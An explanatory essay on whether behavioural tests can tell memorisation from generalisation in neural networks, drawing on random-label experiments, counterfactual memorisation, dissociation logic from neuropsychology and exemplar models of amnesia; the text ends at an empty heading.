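# Whether behavioural tests can distinguish memorisation from generalisation in neural networks

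## What do memorisation and generalisation mean in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its many simple units influences others. A small image classifier has a million or two weights. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of large language models, reports that the largest have trillions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It gives the network many examples, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the network runs on its weights alone, without access to the examples.

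When a trained network gets something right, it may have learned a regularity that also holds for inputs outside its training data (generalisation), or it may be drawing on traces of particular training examples in its weights (memorisation). According to Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, a primary difficulty of the field is that the same behaviour often fits either explanation.

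*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a language model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The model may be reproducing a sentence from its training data. Or it may only have learned that "John Doe" is the usual placeholder for an unnamed man, and would have produced the name after many other openings. Finding the exact sentence in the training data wouldn't settle the question, because the model might have written the sentence without having seen it.

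### Held-out tests

The standard check for generalisation is to keep some examples back. CIFAR-10, for instance, is a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes such as frogs, ships or trucks. Researchers train a network on one part of the collection and score it on the rest. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the formal version. For a classifier $h$ and a training sample $S$ of images $x$ with labels $y$, the training error is the share of the sample that $h$ gets wrong:

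$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : h(x)\neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

The quantity of real interest is the true risk, the probability of a mistake on a fresh item from the same source $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq y]$$

Nobody can compute the true risk directly, since $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, but the error on held-out items estimates it. The generalisation gap is the difference between the true risk and the training error. In the ordinary sense, a network generalises if it behaves correctly on items that were not in its training data. A small gap does not guarantee this, because a network that guesses at random on everything also has essentially no gap.

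Invented data can separate memorisation from generalisation very cleanly. Wang and colleagues built a miniature language of 250 made-up words in which an "N" word must follow every "M" word and a "Q" word must follow every "P" word, with 50 words of each of these types. Each of the 5,000 permitted pairs occurs exactly once in the data set, and they kept a tenth of the sequences for the test. The network has therefore met both words of a test pair many times, but never side by side. If it expects an N word after the M word, it can't be repeating a pair it saw in training.

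A second miniature language also let them measure memorisation. Its rules permit two million six-word sentences, all equally likely, so a network that had learned only the rules would give each sentence a probability of one in two million. Any extra probability on the training sentences must come from learning those particular sentences. In the largest network they trained on this language, the probabilities of the training sentences rose above that baseline late in training, while those of the held-out sentences fell well below it. Ordinary English has no such baseline, because nobody can write down the probabilities that a perfect knowledge of its regularities would give.

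Test questions also leak from the web into training text, and then they are no longer held out. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added benchmark questions and their answers to the training data of a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Four repetitions inflated the score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions inflated it by 19. So most of the effect of four repetitions had faded by the end of training, but the effect of 144 could easily be mistaken for ability.

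### Networks that fitted random labels

Statisticians long had a rule of thumb that a model which fits its training data perfectly has probably fitted the noise too, and will do badly on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made that rule hard to apply to neural networks. They replaced each CIFAR-10 training image's label with a random one and trained ordinary networks with unchanged settings. Random labels contain nothing general to learn, so a network can only get them right by retaining the label for each image, and the networks did so. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with two common safeguards against overfitting (weight decay and random cropping of the images) switched off.

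| Network | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes scores about 10%. The networks fit random labels perfectly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, which has a million images in 1,000 categories. There they reached 95.20% training accuracy, though the team had not tuned the settings for the larger task. Using random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor.

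The training columns are nearly identical, so perfect training accuracy cannot show which kind of learning took place. The experiment shows that networks have the capacity to memorise, but not that they do so when the labels are true. A single network can also learn the regularity in some labels while memorising arbitrary exceptions. When the team randomised only a share of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new images declined steadily as that share grew.

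Theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks generalise. The classical theorems guarantee a small generalisation gap when training can reach only a limited class of models, but networks that can fit random labels don't meet that condition. According to newer explanations, training favours simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data.

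### Three things called memorisation

Researchers use the word "memorisation" for at least three things, and a network can show one without the others.

Verbatim reproduction is the easiest sign of memorisation to observe. The tester gives a language model the opening of a passage and checks whether it supplies the rest word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a correct completion proves that the passage was in the training data. They trained a model, collected passages of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) that it could complete from the first half, deleted those passages from the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment inside their own training run and got 74.4%.

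Liu and colleagues deleted passages from a model's training data, yet the model still reproduced some of them word for word. For every such passage they traced, they found near-copies that had escaped the deletion. When they also removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model reproduced only about 1% of the passages. These tended to be sequences such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that stretch before. Word-for-word output is therefore a mixture, and *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts it into recitation of text that recurs many times, reconstruction of predictable patterns, and recollection of whatever remains.

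Counterfactual dependence is a matter of what would have happened otherwise: would the network do as well on this example if the example had been missing from training? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of an example $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

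Here $A(S)$ is the network that results from training on a random subset $S$ of the data, and $M$ is its performance on $x$, measured in the paper as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. The formula subtracts the average performance of networks trained without the example from the average performance of networks trained with it. The "John Doe" sentence scores near zero if the model would have written it without seeing it in training, and text built from common templates scored low in the paper's measurements. An image with a random label is at the opposite extreme, because a network trained without that image could only guess its label.

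This definition comes closest to what people worry about when they suspect a network of memorising, which is that its behaviour depends on particular examples beyond anything the regularities in the data would explain. The idea comes from psychology, where episodic memory holds particular events and semantic memory holds general knowledge. But the definition handles duplicates awkwardly. A software licence that occurs ten thousand times in the data also scores near zero, even if the model can recite it in full, because deleting one copy leaves 9,999. Whoever uses the measure has to decide whether "the example" means one copy or all of them.

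Classification by similarity to stored examples is a different kind of claim, about how a system produces its answers. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposed that people classify a new item by its likeness to individual examples they remember, without using a summary of the category, and gave an exact formula for likeness. Earlier experiments had found that people classify a category's unseen prototype, the central pattern from which its examples vary, about as fast and accurately as the examples they trained on. Memory for examples could produce this result even if people never abstracted the prototype, because the prototype resembles many of the stored examples at once.

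*How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example. Someone bitten by a German Shepherd becomes nervous around other German Shepherds and other large dogs, but stays relaxed around the neighbour's chihuahua. To respond sensibly to dogs they have never met, this person only needs to remember one dog and sense how similar the others are to it.

A network can generalise from stored examples, so memorisation and generalisation are not opposites. Generalisation is an outcome, and storing examples is one way to reach it. The competing explanation for the same success on new items is that the network has learned a concept. Taylor and colleagues warn against inferring the mechanism from the outcome. They set out to decide whether people generalise from summaries or from separate memories, and came to think that both probably happen.

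A program that stores every training image and gives each new image the label of its nearest stored neighbour would show the same pattern as the random-label results. It would score 100% on its training images whether the labels were true or random, because each image is its own nearest neighbour. On new images, it would beat chance with true labels and fall to chance with random ones. Held-out tests therefore can't exclude this program, although they can exclude bare repetition.

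The same goes for behaviour that looks like rule-following. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-J turn invented adjectives such as "friquish" into nouns. They first checked that none of the words occurred in its training data. They then compared its choices with those of two simpler models, one built on rules and one on stored examples. For adjectives in "-ish", each simpler model agreed with GPT-J 99.7% of the time, so the comparison could not show which described it better. The two models differed in how well they matched GPT-J only for adjectives whose endings behave less regularly.

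Similarity to stored examples is also different from counterfactual dependence, which means that the answer would change if a particular example were removed. If a network stores hundreds of similar examples of frogs, removing one makes little difference. Every answer could therefore come from stored examples even if no single example has a measurable effect.

### Task, process and system

People who argue about memory switch between claims about tasks, processes and systems, often without noticing. A task is what the experimenter sets and scores, such as "Is this a frog?" or "Have you seen this picture before?" A process is how the answer is produced, for instance by comparing the picture with stored ones. A system is what stores the information and carries out the process, such as a group of brain regions or part of a network. Test scores measure performance on tasks, but most of the interesting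 conclusions are about systems.

A single system can handle both recognition and classification. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores a model with one store of examples. To judge whether an item has appeared before, the model adds up the item's similarity to every example in the store. To classify the item, it compares the item's similarity to the examples in each of two categories. The final step differs between the tasks, but the model has no separate system for recognition.

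One task can also draw on several processes. The psychologist Moscovitch thinks it unlikely that any memory test is "process-pure", a phrase he uses with reference to his colleague Larry Jacoby. *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* criticises the habit of treating each task as though it had its own process, and points out that well-defined tests of working memory do not prove that a working-memory system exists. The same caution applies to a test of whether a network has been given an item before.

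Even strong evidence for a process does not settle what the system stores. Medin and Schaffer said that people may have knowledge about whole categories, and claimed only that classification judgements don't use it. In earlier detailed versions of exemplar theory, each new item adds a new record to memory. In *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, Ashby and Rosedahl (2017) described a brain model in which learning adds no records and only changes the strength of connections between cells. They proved that under suitable conditions this model makes exactly the same predictions as those earlier versions.

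An artificial network is in much the same position. It has connection strengths but no readable list of examples, so saying that it stores examples has to mean, more loosely, that its weights make it respond as if it were comparing new items with old ones. If an exemplar model fits the network's behaviour well, that is evidence for this description of the process, but it is little evidence of how many stores the process uses.

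## What does it show when one test is affected and another is not?

Psychologists were asking how many systems lie behind a set of test scores long before anyone could ask this about a neural network. Their main evidence was the dissociation, in which an injury or an experimental change lowers performance on one test but not, or much less, on another. The usual argument is that damage to something both tests depend on should have lowered both scores, so if only one fell, the injury must have damaged something that only that test depends on.

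The first step is unreliable because two tests can need the same thing in different amounts. In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Davies takes an example from Karl Lashley's work on rats, published in 1930. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, but rats could lose up to half the cortex and still run a simpler one. The same tissue could serve both habits, with the complex one depending on more of it, and Lashley did not conclude that the brain has a separate system for each maze.

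Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the ability to do so by touch survives, vision might just be more vulnerable. To address this, Hans-Lukas Teuber asked in 1955 for evidence of a second injury, elsewhere in the brain, that impairs touch and spares vision. He called the two results together a double dissociation. Later neuropsychologists dropped the requirement that the injuries be in different parts of the brain, and used the pattern to argue for separate mental components rather than separate places in the brain.

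Two patients, H.M. and K.F., became a standard example. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, H.M. could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory. On this view, H.M. had lost only the later stage. But K.F., who had a severe head injury, could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice later recalled that when Elizabeth Warrington described the case to him, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Theorists then added a route into long-term memory that bypasses the store used for repeating digits.

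Inferring two systems from two patients requires several assumptions. Each test must mainly measure one process, and each injury must affect only one process, which is called selective influence. The scores must also be comparable, so that an unchanged score means an unchanged process and a larger drop means a larger loss. Neuropsychologists also assume that all healthy people have the same components, and that injury can remove components but not create new ones.

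### One quantity behind two tests

It is easy to build a single dissociation out of one quantity. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use this formula to illustrate how the strength of a memory, $s$, might determine the probability of recalling it:

$$P = 1-\exp\left(-\left(\frac{s}{50}\right)^{6}\right)$$

The curve for this first test, the hard test, is S-shaped. Recall is almost impossible when the memory is weak, improves steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%. The easy test uses 25 instead of 50, so half the strength gives the same score. On a third test, the steady test, the percentage correct equals the strength. The table gives the scores in per cent at three strengths.

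| Memory strength | Easy test | Hard test | Steady test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| 40 | 100 | 23 | 40 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

If an illness lowers the strength of a person's only memory system from 60 to 40, the score on the hard test falls sharply, but the score on the easy test doesn't change because the test is too easy to show the loss. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the illness attacks one memory system and spares another. Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody would take as evidence of two reading systems.

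A single quantity can still produce a double dissociation if the term is defined too loosely, as two people each doing better on a different test. For example, a person with a memory strength of 40 might score 100 on the easy test and 40 on the steady test, while a person with a strength of 15 scores 5 on the easy test and 15 on the steady one. Their dissociations run in opposite directions, but all four scores depend only on memory strength.

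The first person beats the second on both tests, so a difference in one quantity could explain the results. Shallice, in a 1988 book, therefore argued for comparing the patients with each other on each test, requiring A to beat B on one and B to beat A on the other. One quantity cannot produce this crossover as long as more of it never lowers a score, because whoever has more will do at least as well on every test. A properly defined double dissociation therefore resists the objection that one test was merely harder.

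### Scores are not amounts of memory

Ceilings are the most obvious case of a wider problem, which is that equal changes in score can reflect unequal changes in memory strength. Suppose one group's recall on the hard test falls from 95% to 75% and another's from 60% to 40%. Both groups have lost 20 points, and neither is at the ceiling, but by the formula the first has lost about 7.2 units of memory strength and the second about 4.6. Whether the two groups forgot equally depends on whether forgetting is measured in words recalled or in memory strength.

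Wagenmakers and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. On a 100 km journey, going at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while going at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. The same 10 km/h increase saves different amounts of time depending on the starting speed.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which results still hold when the relation between the hidden quantity and the score is unknown. If we can assume only that more of the quantity means a higher score, only crossovers are certain to hold for the quantity itself. When a manipulation lowers both scores but lowers one more, some rescaling could make the two losses equal or reverse their order. We can conclude more if we know something about the shape of the curve relating the quantity to the score. If it flattens out towards the top, for instance, two lines that spread apart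 as scores rise must also spread apart in the hidden quantity, but lines that draw together towards the top remain ambiguous.

This point was important, but thirty-three years later experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of it. Wagenmakers and colleagues reached that conclusion after looking at citations, textbooks and published articles, and questioning students and staff.

### What a crossover leaves open

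A crossover rules out a single quantity that raises both scores as it increases, but it does not rule out a single system, because more than one part of a system can vary. Suppose a system has two parts, each working at a level of 100. The score on the first test is 80% of the first part's level plus 20% of the second's, and the second test reverses these weights. Halving the first part's level gives scores of 60 on the first test and 90 on the second. Halving the second part's level instead gives 90 and 60. This is a crossover, even though both tests depend on both parts.

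Chater, in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, collects cases of this sort from outside psychology. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet nobody infers that people digest the two foods with separate systems. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin but can still put the shot, and another has blisters from putting the shot but can still throw the javelin, because the two events press on different parts of the same hand.

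Injuries can also dissociate two tasks that normally use exactly the same parts, because different backup strategies are available for each task. In another of Chater's cases, people stand and use the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it, while someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit.

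A double dissociation may occur even when there are no separate systems. Shallice pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different places form a double dissociation, since each can see where the other cannot. It would be odd to say that neighbouring patches of the visual field belong to separate systems.

How damaging these cases are depends on what counts as a system. In *Single Versus Multiple Systems of Learning and Memory*, Ashby and Ell concede that a single system could produce a crossover if it had two parallel subsystems that each mattered more for a different task. They add that such a system is so similar to two systems that it hardly supports the view that there is only one.

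Ashby and Ell propose three criteria for separate systems. Mathematically, each system must make some predictions about behaviour that the other can't match. Psychologically, the two must use different processes. Biologically, they must use different structures or pathways in the brain, which Ashby and Ell regard as the gold standard. By the first criterion, a process that only works together with another, and predicts no behaviour by itself, is a component and not a system. A crossover in test scores is good evidence that at least two things can vary separately, but it is rarely enough to establish whether those things are systems.

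### Mixed tests and missing effects

Dissociations are easiest to interpret when each test measures one process and each manipulation affects one process. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, wrote that most, if not all, psychologists would now reject the assumption of selective influence. People taking a general knowledge test may remember where they read an answer, and people taking a memory test may make an educated guess.

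Mixed tests can also hide two systems that really exist. Suppose people use system A on a proportion $p$ of the trials in the first test, and system B on the rest. One injury lowers A's success rate on that test by $d_A$, and another lowers B's by $d_B$. The first injury then costs $p\,d_A$ and the second costs $(1-p)\,d_B$. Ashby and Ell show that a crossover requires the first loss to be the larger on this test:

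$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{d_B}{d_A}$$

A double dissociation requires that an injury to system A lower one test's score more than an injury to system B does, and that the reverse hold for the other test. This can fail to happen even when there are two systems. If people use A on 70% of the trials in the first test and B on the rest, they use A about 2.3 times as often as B. If the second test relies more on B, and the injury to B does three times as much harm per trial as the injury to A, then the injury to B will lower both scores more. Failing to find a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence for a single system.

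"Spared" usually means only that the researchers found no significant difference. Suppose an injury lowers a score from 80% to 75%, and each condition has 50 questions. The standard error of the difference is about eight points, so in most experiments of that size researchers would miss the fall and report that the ability had survived. A noisier test makes a real effect even easier to miss. Ashby and Ell mention an argument that some well-known dissociations in memory may have arisen because one kind of test is more reliable than the other, so an effect of the same size is detected on the reliable test and missed on the other.

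Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a different pattern, which they called a reversed association. In an example with three conditions, scores on both tests rise from 50 to 70 between the first condition and the second. Between the second and the third, one score rises to 80 and the other falls to 60. An experimenter can detect each of these changes, so the inference doesn't depend on an effect being absent, and it doesn't require the tests to be pure.

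A single process can't produce this pattern if each score moves in only one direction as the process gets stronger. The two scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions, but here they sometimes move together and sometimes move in opposite directions. A crossover alone rules out a single process only under the stronger assumption that both scores rise as the process gets stronger. State-trace analysis, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Bamber, tests for the same kind of pattern.

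Even a reversed association doesn't show that two processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij prove this in *Beyond Existence* with a counterexample. Suppose the score on one test is the sum of two processes, $p_1 + p_2$, and the second process depends entirely on the first, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. The score is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the other test simply rises with $p_1$, the two scores rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, which is a reversed association.

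### Circular reasoning and the reply to it

Some critics think the method assumes its own conclusion. Most brain injuries impair many abilities at once, but a researcher who believes in separate modules can set these mixed cases aside as impure and keep looking for a patient with one clean deficit. The researcher then counts that patient as evidence for modules, even though belief in modules was the reason for setting the other cases aside. Goldberg, in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, calls the inference from such strong dissociations circular.

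A related complaint, which Ashby and Ell associate with Van Orden and colleagues, is that the method finds too many systems. Cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of particular widths. If one animal loses the cells for narrow stripes and another loses those for wide stripes, they will show a double dissociation, and the same could happen for every width in between. Ashby and Ell advise using the method only on pairs of tasks where there is already a serious dispute over whether one system or several are involved. This is sensible, but it means that a dissociation isn't enough to show separate systems, because researchers also need a theory to choose the tests beforehand.

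Defenders reply that nobody should have treated dissociations as proof. Teuber had encouraged the idea by writing that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but Davies finds few neuropsychologists who clearly claimed a special rule of inference. Following the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, Davies describes the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, as in the rest of science. K.F.'s case was useful because it made one theory of memory much harder to believe, even though it did not show that any particular theory was right.

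Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, put the point in a way that lends itself to arithmetic: what matters is how well a theory predicts the observed pattern and how well its rivals do. In the notation of probability, for a result $D$,

$$\frac{P(\text{two systems}\mid D)}{P(\text{one system}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{two systems})}{P(D\mid \text{one system})}\times\frac{P(\text{two systems})}{P(\text{one system})}$$

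Suppose, for illustration, that a single dissociation would turn up in 80% of experiments if there were two systems and in 60% if there were one. Finding a single dissociation should then raise the odds of two systems by a factor of only 1.3. If a crossover would turn up in 50% of experiments with two systems and 5% with one, finding a crossover should raise those odds tenfold.

But the 5% figure assumes a fair sample. A researcher who searches hundreds of patients for the right pattern will probably find it whichever theory is true, so the factor shrinks towards one. This part of the circularity objection is sound, and researchers can address it by reporting all the cases.

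On this reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle, but grants that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it. Davies could accept that. The two sides still disagree about how easily single systems produce crossovers, which logic alone cannot settle.

### Two tests for a network

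For a neural network, one test might measure memory for particular training items and the other accuracy on new ones. The manipulations could be further training on other data, noise added to the weights, or a change in the training data. This avoids some of the difficulties of studying patients. Researchers don't know how well a patient would have scored before the injury, but they can test the same network before and after a manipulation, make as many copies as the budget allows, and use enough questions to make a finding of no effect informative.

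In the random-label experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, random labels cut accuracy on new images to chance but left one network's accuracy on its training images at 100%. This is a dissociation by the definition above. But training accuracy was at ceiling with both true and random labels, so we can't tell from it whether the random labels were any harder to retain.

All-or-nothing scores can create the opposite illusion, that memorisation is more fragile than generalisation. Suppose a language model must continue a training passage for 25 tokens without a mistake, and it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, regardless of the tokens before it. It will complete 78% of such passages. If mild damage lowers its accuracy to 95% per token, on both old and new text, it will complete only 28%. A researcher who scored whole passages on the memory test but single tokens on the test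 with new text would see memorisation fall sharply and generalisation hardly change. Using the same measure on both tests, as Ashby and Ell require, would avoid this error.

Loftus's problem also arises with output probabilities. A manipulation might halve the probability of a memorised word from 0.9 to 0.45, and that of the right word in a new sentence from 0.02 to 0.01. The first drop is 45 times the second, but the two are equal on a logarithmic scale, which researchers commonly use for language models. A crossover would appear on either scale.

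Assuming selective influence is no safer in a network than in a brain, because many behaviours share the same weights. When Bullinaria and Chater retrained small damaged networks, the relearning could create, remove or reverse a dissociation. Changing the training data is more precise than damaging the weights, and it makes a crossover quite easy to produce.

In a hypothetical collection of labelled photographs, 100 of the frogs are labelled "ship". A memory test checks whether a network labels those 100 photographs "ship", and a second test measures its accuracy on new photographs. Network A trains on the collection without the 100 frogs. It does well on new photographs but fails the memory test, because it labels most of the 100 "frog". Network B trains on all the photographs, but with random labels on everything except the 100. If it fits its training data perfectly, it passes the memory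 test by labelling all 100 "ship", but its accuracy on new photographs is at chance.

We can replace both networks with the program from the previous section, which stores every training photograph and gives each new one the label of its nearest stored neighbour. Version A has not stored the 100 frogs, so it will tend to match them with other frogs. Version B has stored them and labels them as ships, but its labels for new photographs are random. The crossover still appears, even though the program has only one store and one way of using it.

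## Can people classify new items without remembering the old ones?

The best-known dissociation between memory for examples and knowledge of a category comes from people with amnesia. In 1993, Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed amnesic patients and healthy volunteers 40 patterns of nine dots and asked them to point to the centre dot in each. They didn't mention a category, but they had made every pattern from a single prototype that the participants never saw. They moved the prototype's dots a long way in random directions, which researchers call a high distortion.

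They then revealed that the patterns had all belonged to one category, and asked the participants to sort 84 new patterns into members and non-members. The members were four copies of the prototype, 20 new high distortions, and 20 low distortions, in which the dots had moved less. The other 40 patterns were random. In a separate recognition test, participants looked at five unrelated patterns, eight times each, and later had to tell them from five new ones.

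The patients classified 59.9% of the patterns correctly, and the healthy group did about as well. On the recognition test, the healthy group scored roughly 80% and the patients did much worse, though still better than chance. Both groups accepted the prototype as a member most often, then the low distortions, then the high distortions, as if they had learned the prototype. Knowlton and Squire concluded that amnesia damages a memory system that stores individual items but spares a second system that extracts what the items have in common without the person being aware of it.

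Squire and Knowlton (1995), in *Learning about categories in the absence of memory*, studied E.P., a patient with no detectable memory for particular items. After looking at 40 training patterns, he classified new ones as well as healthy people did, scoring 61.1%. For the recognition test, he saw a single pattern 40 times in a row but still couldn't pick it out at better than chance, while healthy people scored 95%.

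Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, had already found a similar result with a set of rules called an artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a string of consonants, and strings that no path can spell are ungrammatical. Thirteen patients with amnesia and 14 healthy people studied grammatical strings, then classified new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. The patients classified the new strings as well as the healthy group did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

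The patients also did worse when told to classify each string by comparing it with the studied ones. This counts against the idea that they normally make such comparisons, although deliberately recalling old strings is harder than sensing that a new one looks familiar. The result doesn't show that anyone learned the rules, because new grammatical strings also tend to look like the studied ones. Only an experiment that varies grammaticality and similarity separately could show which mattered.

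### One store with lower sensitivity

In *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) argued that a single store of examples could produce the dot-pattern results. They used the generalized context model, a descendant of Medin and Schaffer's theory, in which people judge both whether an item belongs to the category and whether they have seen it before by adding up its similarity to everything in memory.

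Curtis (2017), in *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, sets out the equations. After 40 studied patterns, the probability that someone accepts a new pattern as a member of the category is

$$P(\text{member}) = \frac{40\,s}{40\,s + k_C}$$

where $s$ is the pattern's average similarity to the studied ones, and $k_C$ is a criterion that is higher for more cautious people. On the recognition test, an old pattern matches its own copy in memory, with similarity $\delta$, and also has some similarity to the other four. A new pattern has only its similarity to the five studied ones:

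$$P(\text{"old"}\mid \text{old}) = \frac{\delta + 4s}{\delta + 4s + k_R} \qquad P(\text{"old"}\mid \text{new}) = \frac{5s}{5s + k_R}$$

Nosofsky and Zaki asked people to rate how alike pairs of patterns looked, and raised each rating to a power $c$, which they called the sensitivity, to get the similarity. As sensitivity falls, different patterns seem more alike, so close matches are no longer the only ones that count for much. The values that best fitted Knowlton and Squire's data were 5.18 for healthy people and 2.99 for amnesic patients.

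A made-up example shows the effect of this difference. Suppose people rate unrelated patterns 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, patterns from the same category 0.5 and identical patterns 1. Suppose also that each group sets its criteria so that it wrongly accepts items as often as it wrongly rejects them. The equations then give these results.

| | Healthy, $c = 5.18$ | Amnesic, $c = 2.99$ |
|---|---|---|
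| Similarity of unrelated patterns | 0.009 | 0.065 |
| Similarity within the category | 0.028 | 0.126 |
| Similarity of identical patterns | 1 | 1 |
| Correct on classification | 64% | 58% |
| Correct on recognition | 83% | 66% |

Lower sensitivity reduces recognition by 17 points but classification by only six. A healthy person recognises an old pattern easily because its exact copy in memory outweighs everything else. Lower sensitivity makes unrelated patterns count about seven times as much, while the exact copy counts the same as before, so new patterns start to seem familiar. The patterns in the classification test have no exact copies in memory to begin with. Lower sensitivity makes both members and non-members of the category more similar to the stored patterns, and members remain more similar than non-members by a smaller margin.

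So this account predicts a small loss on classification rather than none, and researchers who can recruit only a dozen or so patients could easily miss a six-point difference. Curtis reports that when Safa Zaki pooled the published experiments in 2004, amnesic patients were slightly but reliably worse at classification. Defenders of separate systems object that Zaki's analysis mixed several kinds of category learning, not just the dot-pattern kind.

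Nosofsky and Zaki also tried to produce the same pattern in people without brain damage by delaying the test. The participants' results closely matched the patients'. College students tested after a week scored 57% on classification.

Evidence from outside amnesia research supports the idea that one process could serve both memory and generalisation. Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, showed students ten pictures of large dogs. Half the students had to memorise the pictures, and the other half learned that these dogs had "beta cells". The first group was then tested on which pictures they had seen before, and the second on which dogs had beta cells. Across the test pictures, the two groups' rates of saying "yes" correlated at about 0.95, and a model with one store of examples and one similarity rule fitted both groups' responses. This shows that one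 process is enough to explain the results, but two separate systems might also produce a high correlation if both responded to similarity.

E.P.'s results are harder to explain with the model, because E.P. scored 61.1% on classification with recognition at chance. In the example above, reducing sensitivity to about 1 would bring recognition down to 53%, but classification would also fall to 53%.

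### Poorly stored examples

Amnesia might also affect how well people store items in the first place. This is easy to simulate in MINERVA 2, a model of memory that the psychologist Douglas Hintzman introduced in the 1980s. The model represents each item as a list of features with values of +1 or −1, and stores every item as a separate trace. It copies each feature into the trace with probability $L$, and otherwise records a zero.

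A test item $p$ activates all the traces at once. Its similarity to trace $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j M_{ij}}{n_R}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of that trace, and $n_R$ is the number of features that are not zero in at least one of the two, the item or the trace. The trace's activation is the cube of this similarity, so close matches dominate. The sum of the activations, the echo intensity, serves as a measure of familiarity. The traces themselves, weighted by their activations, also add up to a composite pattern called the echo.

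In 2010 Jamieson, Holmes and Mewhort used this model to simulate the artificial-grammar experiment, treating amnesia as a low value of $L$. Raising $L$ improved both classification and recognition, but recognition improved faster, so a low $L$ would impair recognition more than classification. The model stored only strings and extracted no rules.

Curtis applied an updated version to the dot-pattern experiment, with $L = 0.2$ for the patients and 0.7 for healthy people. The simulated acceptance rates for the different kinds of pattern correlated at 0.94 with the observed rates. The change in $L$ had little effect on classification but a large effect on recognition.

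A rough calculation shows why. Curtis's version scores the match between the echo and the test item on a scale where 1 is perfect. If a studied item retrieves only its own trace, the match is about $\sqrt{L}$, which falls from 0.84 to 0.45 when $L$ drops from 0.7 to 0.2. If the prototype retrieves 40 traces equally, each agreeing with it on 75% of their stored features, as in Curtis's simulation, the match falls only from 0.95 to 0.82 because the traces fill in each other's missing features. Classification can therefore combine many incomplete traces, while recognising a particular item depends mostly on that item's own trace.

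Jamieson and colleagues also tested the idea on healthy people. One group had six seconds to study each string and the other had 100 milliseconds. The groups' classification scores did not differ, but the 100-millisecond group was worse at recognition. The experiment produced the patients' pattern in people without brain damage. It does not settle how many systems healthy people have, because 100 milliseconds might be too short for a system that stores items but long enough for one that extracts regularities.

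### Classification without any training

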